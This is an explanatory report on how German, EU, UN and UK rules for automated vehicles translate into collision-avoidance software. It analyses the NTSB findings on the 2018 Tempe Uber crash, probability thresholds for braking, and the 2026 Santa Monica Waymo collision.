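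The code isn't law, but parts of it became law in 2021. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, set out to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular service, at first in defined operating areas. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which lists what such a vehicle must be able to do. Its accident-avoidance system has to meet three conditions:

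- It aims to avoid harm and to reduce it.
- If it can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it takes their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering human life whichever way it goes, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

Section 1e also covers the blocked lane from the Stanford experiments. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, usually a safe stop. It can then suggest manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who may approve one. Gerdes and Thornton's original controller, which weighed the law against delay, would not comply.

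A designer could translate the code and the Act as follows.

| Rule | Form in the software |
|---|---|
| Avoid and reduce harm | A cost on total risk |
| Human life before property | A ranking: minimise the danger to people, then the damage |
| No weighing by personal characteristics | A forbidden input: no age or gender in the harm estimate or the weights |
| No sacrificing of bystanders | A constraint: no bystander's risk may exceed what it would be if the car braked in lane |
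| No breaking traffic law to continue | A hard constraint that only the supervisor can lift |

The priority for life over property can't apply at every moment, because all driving puts someone at a little risk and a car that put minimising danger to people above everything else would never drive. Section 1e avoids this problem by applying the priority only when some harm is unavoidable. The Munich planner goes further than the law by leaving property out altogether, but in ordinary driving it trades risk against travel time, which the priority doesn't address.

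Gros and colleagues note that German law prohibits the use of age, so a German car would have to drop their "fair innings" weight. They would also have to estimate the other weights again, because the weights depend heavily on one another. Evans and colleagues concede that their example ranking by age conflicts with the code, and suggest ranking by type of road user instead.

Older pedestrians are also more likely to be badly hurt at a given speed. A harm formula that included age would be more accurate, but it would steer the car away from the old and towards the young, which is the kind of weighing the rule forbids. A car that uses age only to predict movement, for example by slowing down because children tend to run into the road, isn't choosing between lives, and the wording of section 1e, which concerns unavoidable danger, doesn't seem to prevent it.

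The rule about bystanders is the hardest to translate. The commission forbade offsetting victims but still wanted cars to minimise harm. Geisslinger reconciles the two by pointing out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. On this view, a program that reduces the number of casualties is justifiable if it lowers every road user's risk equally, and Geisslinger thinks the Munich planner does this.

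That depends on when one measures the risk. The planner may well make everyone safer over years of driving, but it may not in a single scene, because with equal weights it can swerve to share a pedestrian's risk with a driver who would otherwise have faced none. The constraint in the table would forbid that. Pickering and Burnham's steering system would violate it more clearly, because it drives into pedestrians who were in no danger until the car turned.

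### EU, UN and UK rules

According to Geisslinger, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also ban weighing people by personal characteristics. Under these rules, the car may not put protecting its occupants ahead of protecting people outside it, and it should take the vulnerability of road users into account.

The rule on people outside the car puts a legal limit on the ethical knob. It most naturally means that w may not exceed 1 in the formula J = w × R_inside + R_outside. An occupant could then turn the knob from impartial towards altruistic, but not towards egoistic. This would leave some room for the user choice that an EU expert group recommended in its guidelines. Both of Evans and colleagues' profiles would probably conflict with the rule, because under each one the car hits the pedestrian to spare the passengers at one of the two speeds.

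Even with a limit on w, an inspector would also have to examine the harm estimate. Pickering and Burnham gave everyone equal weight, yet their injury scale still favoured occupants.

British and UN rules give less guidance on whom to protect first. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark and doesn't rank the possible victims of a crash. The UN regulation on lane-keeping systems comes closer to the bystander constraint, because its conditions on swerving protect people in the next lane whoever they are.

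None of these laws gives a value for R_max, the weight on equality or γ. Geisslinger also finds that they lack a way to check compliance, and suggests either requiring manufacturers to disclose how they meet the ethical requirements or testing their cars in set scenarios. Disclosure helps only if people can interpret the software, which is hard when it uses neural networks.

Scenario tests would work for any design. To check for the forbidden input, an inspector could run the same unavoidable collision twice, once with a child and once with an adult who moves in the same way, and see whether the car takes the same path. If the paths differ, the cause may be the perception software rather than a weight. Geisslinger warns that this software may detect some groups of people less reliably than others, and a car can't give equal protection to someone it hasn't detected.

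## What the car knew before a fatal crash: Tempe, 2018

An ethical controller can act only on information from the car's sensors and software. In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car detected a woman more than five seconds before hitting her, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The car was a Volvo SUV running experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The woman, who was 49 and pushing a bicycle, died at the scene.

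The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's records.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and nothing blocked the view. The car was travelling in the right-hand of two through lanes at close to the 45 mph (20 m/s) limit. The woman walked from the central reservation on the car's left towards the right-hand kerb, at a place with no crosswalk.

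| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
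| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first detection came from the radar, and the later classifications came from the lidar, a laser scanner. Neither sensor reported a fault. The car slowed slightly near the end because it had planned a right turn at the next junction.

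NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predicted paths were so poor. The software assigned goals to objects based on their classification. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also used an object's past positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed, so it treated the woman as a new object each time it reclassified her. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as one.

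Her positions alone would have given a better forecast. She was about 10 feet from the edge of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact and about 10 feet further on at 3.9 seconds, a walking speed of roughly 1.7 m/s. At that speed she would reach the middle of the car's lane in another 3.9 seconds, just as the car arrived. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, but it doesn't require classifying the object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or anything else.

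### One second of waiting

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation the car couldn't resolve within its normal braking limits. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

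After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and start to slow the car gently. In Tempe it did this 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required steady braking of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could brake at 9.0 m/s² on that road, but Uber limited it to 7 m/s². Uber also let the braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the 7 m/s² limit took 1.4 seconds. The next table shows the estimated results of different settings.

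| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Wait one second, as happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits | 15.5 m/s |
| The same, with braking building up four times as fast | about 10 m/s |
| Brake at once at 9.0 m/s², with no build-up | Stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would still have kept the car from braking hard in time. Uber later removed the delay and raised that limit to the value in the third row.

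Braking hard only when the collision is avoidable is also an ethical preference, even if nobody at Uber thought of it as one. It amounts to a cost function that gives every collision the same score, so hitting someone at 10 m/s is no better than hitting them at 17 m/s. All the injury formulas in the designs above would score the slower collision as less harmful.

### Causes outside perception

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and was looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact.

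The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing causes. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also cites Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected.

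The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have provided a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how the braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it can't show that the system would have recognised her that night. A closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle provides better evidence, because a real car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

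An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimates that the operator had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. This estimate is slightly low because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time left before impact at constant speed, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed.

These causes explain why nothing made up for the software's mistakes, but the mistakes are no less important for a driverless car, which has no operator to take over.

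### What an ethical controller would have received

If the Volvo had carried one of the ethical controllers but kept Uber's classifications and predicted paths, the controller would have had the following information at three moments.

| Time before impact | Distance left | Steady braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 48 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

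**At 2.5 seconds**, the input was a bicycle travelling along the next lane. A ranked controller would correctly have put it in the top category, with pedestrians and cyclists. But the car was predicted to miss it, so every slack variable would have been zero and the car would have driven on. Pickering and Burnham's injury-based system would not have started, because it acts only when a collision is unavoidable.

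The centres of the two lanes are 4.1 m apart. With the 0.5 m standard deviation from the earlier cyclist example, the Munich planner would have estimated the chance of contact at a few in a billion, below even the strictest risk cap that Geisslinger tried. Its 2-second plan would also have ended before the car reached the pedestrian.

Steering could easily have helped at this point. A car at 20 m/s needs between 14 and 31 m to move 2 m sideways, depending on the assumptions about grip and delay, and this car had 48 m. Ordinary braking would have been enough on its own, but nothing prompted any controller to brake or steer.

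**At 1.5 seconds before impact**, the car's software had detected an unknown, stationary object partly in its lane. Under Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, it would fall into the lowest category, "any other object". The injury-based system defines no penalty for hitting an unknown object, and the Munich planner has neither a mass nor a harm curve for one. All three could still have tried to avoid it, since an empty path is better than hitting something.

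Uber's software planned to steer to the right of the object, which would have made sense if it had been stationary, but the woman was walking to the right. The car could have passed behind her, on the left, under most of the assumptions about grip, if the other lane was clear. A controller could have chosen that side only with information about which way she was moving. Braking would have helped whichever way she walked, which supports Hölzer's argument for making braking the default.

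At 1.2 seconds, the input finally showed a bicycle in the car's path. The ranked controller would have given it top priority. The Munich planner would have calculated a high probability of collision and close to the maximum harm. The injury-based system would have favored an empty lane, where its injury score is zero. All of them would have braked, steered left or done both, because there was only one person to protect and no one else to endanger. A swerve might just have worked, but only under the optimistic assumptions.

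Even then, Uber's one-second delay, if left in place, would have kept the controller's decision from reaching the brakes. An inspector who examined only the controller's weights and rankings would have missed this delay, which was the most important rule.

### When the car is only fairly sure

Uber's software passed on one label at a time. A better system could pass on probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an object is a person, and let the controller weigh them. Such a system can still make choices that many people would find alarming.

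The speeds in Tempe happen to be almost the same as those in Pickering and Burnham's 20 m/s example, where hitting the barrier with one occupant has a corrected cost of about 348 and hitting two pedestrians costs 476.4. Now suppose the car isn't sure that the two objects in the next lane are people. If they are traffic cones, hitting them costs nothing. With a probability p that they are people, the expected cost of steering into them is 476.4p, so the car steers into them if

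476.4p < 348

which means whenever p is below about 0.73.

At p = 0.7, the expected cost is 333, and the car steers into two objects that are probably people. A cruder controller that accepted the most likely label would treat the objects as people and hit the barrier instead. If p were below 0.5, both controllers would hit the objects.

The threshold also depends on how many people there might be. If the objects are either all people or all cones, the threshold falls to 0.49 for three objects and 0.37 for four. A single object has no threshold, because the car would steer into it even if the object were certain to be a pedestrian.

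One argument for the expected-cost rule is that the occupant's injury is certain and the pedestrians' is not, so ignoring the difference would give the occupant's injury too little weight. But this argument works only if p is accurate, and a classifier's confidence score isn't automatically a probability. If objects that score 0.7 are people 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 429, and the car should have hit the barrier.

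Such a score could be unreliable, since the Tempe labels changed several times in about a second. Updating a belief from one reading to the next, as Thornton's crosswalk controller does, would smooth out some of these changes. The result also depends on which probabilities the software adds together. If it gives an object a 30% chance of being a pedestrian, 35% of being a cyclist and 35% of being debris, no single label reaches 50%, but the pedestrian and cyclist probabilities add up to a 65% chance that a person is there.

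### Caution and false alarms

One remedy is to make the car more cautious about hitting anything that might be a person. Multiplying the pedestrian cost by 10 lowers the threshold in the barrier example from 0.73 to 0.073. But among objects with a true probability of 0.073 of being a person, about 13 in 14 are not people. In each of those cases, the car would drive its occupant into a concrete barrier to avoid traffic cones.

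Caution is much cheaper when the car can respond by slowing down. Let H be the harm of failing to respond to a person and F the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + H)

If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever p is above 0.1%. If a needless emergency stop is 50 times as bad as needless slowing, the threshold for hard braking is nearly 5%. A car can therefore slow down early, on little evidence, and make violent manoeuvres only when it has more. Uber's design had no such intermediate response. The car drove normally until it detected an emergency, then waited for more evidence even though little time was left.

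A simple version would treat any unknown object standing on the road as a possible person, and slow down. In Tempe, the lidar first detected an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, about 100 m away. If the car had started slowing at 1.5 m/s² then, it would have been travelling at 14 m/s when the software identified the emergency, with more than 30 m left. It could then have stopped in about 23 m within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The situation would not have counted as an emergency, so the one-second delay would not have applied.

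If the object had turned out to be a cardboard box, slowing for four seconds and then speeding up again at the same rate would have delayed the car by about 1.2 seconds. That seems acceptable for one box. But on a street where the software reports an unknown object every 100 m, the car would rarely reach its normal speed, and passengers and the drivers behind would soon notice.

Relabelling unknown objects as pedestrians would not have been enough by itself. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from crosswalks, and it would still have discarded the woman's past positions each time her label changed. The car also has to slow down in case the object moves, or keep the object's past positions when its label changes.

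Hard braking and swerving need a higher threshold because they can injure people too. Arab and colleagues list evasive manoeuvres made without a real hazard as a danger, because they could cause a rear-end collision or loss of control. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they show why Uber would worry about sudden braking. Treating unknown objects as people is therefore safer when the car is deciding whether to slow down than when it is choosing what to hit.

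### What has changed since

Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also braked hard to reduce the force of a collision it couldn't prevent. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car classified the woman correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her, and braked in time.

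Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the one-second delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty taxi had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left. It was travelling at 17 mph, and five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The taxi braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries.

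In a blog post quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), Waymo said its taxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, braking removed at least 87% of the taxi's kinetic energy. The taxi braked hard when the child appeared from between two vehicles, whereas Uber's car in Tempe did almost nothing despite having a clear view for more than five seconds.

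The comparison suggests that detection and emergency braking have improved, but it doesn't show by how much. The 6 mph figure is Waymo's own, and NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the cause or give times for the first detection or the start of braking. One collision in daylight can't establish how often current cars miss or misclassify people, particularly at night. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

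Recent simulations don't test whether a car can locate an obstacle. Arab and colleagues, for example, assume that the sensors have already done so, so their results show only what a car can do once it has that information.

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, opened its own investigation five days after the Santa Monica collision. It set out to examine whether the taxi had used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). This is the problem of Thornton's hidden pedestrian, where the important choice is how fast to drive before anyone comes into view.

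Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the taxi's speed mattered. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the taxi did, takes 17² − 6² = 253 units, and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the taxi had braked with the same force from the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below about 16 mph. It was within the 25 mph limit at the collision site, but about 40 feet earlier it had left a 15 mph zone.
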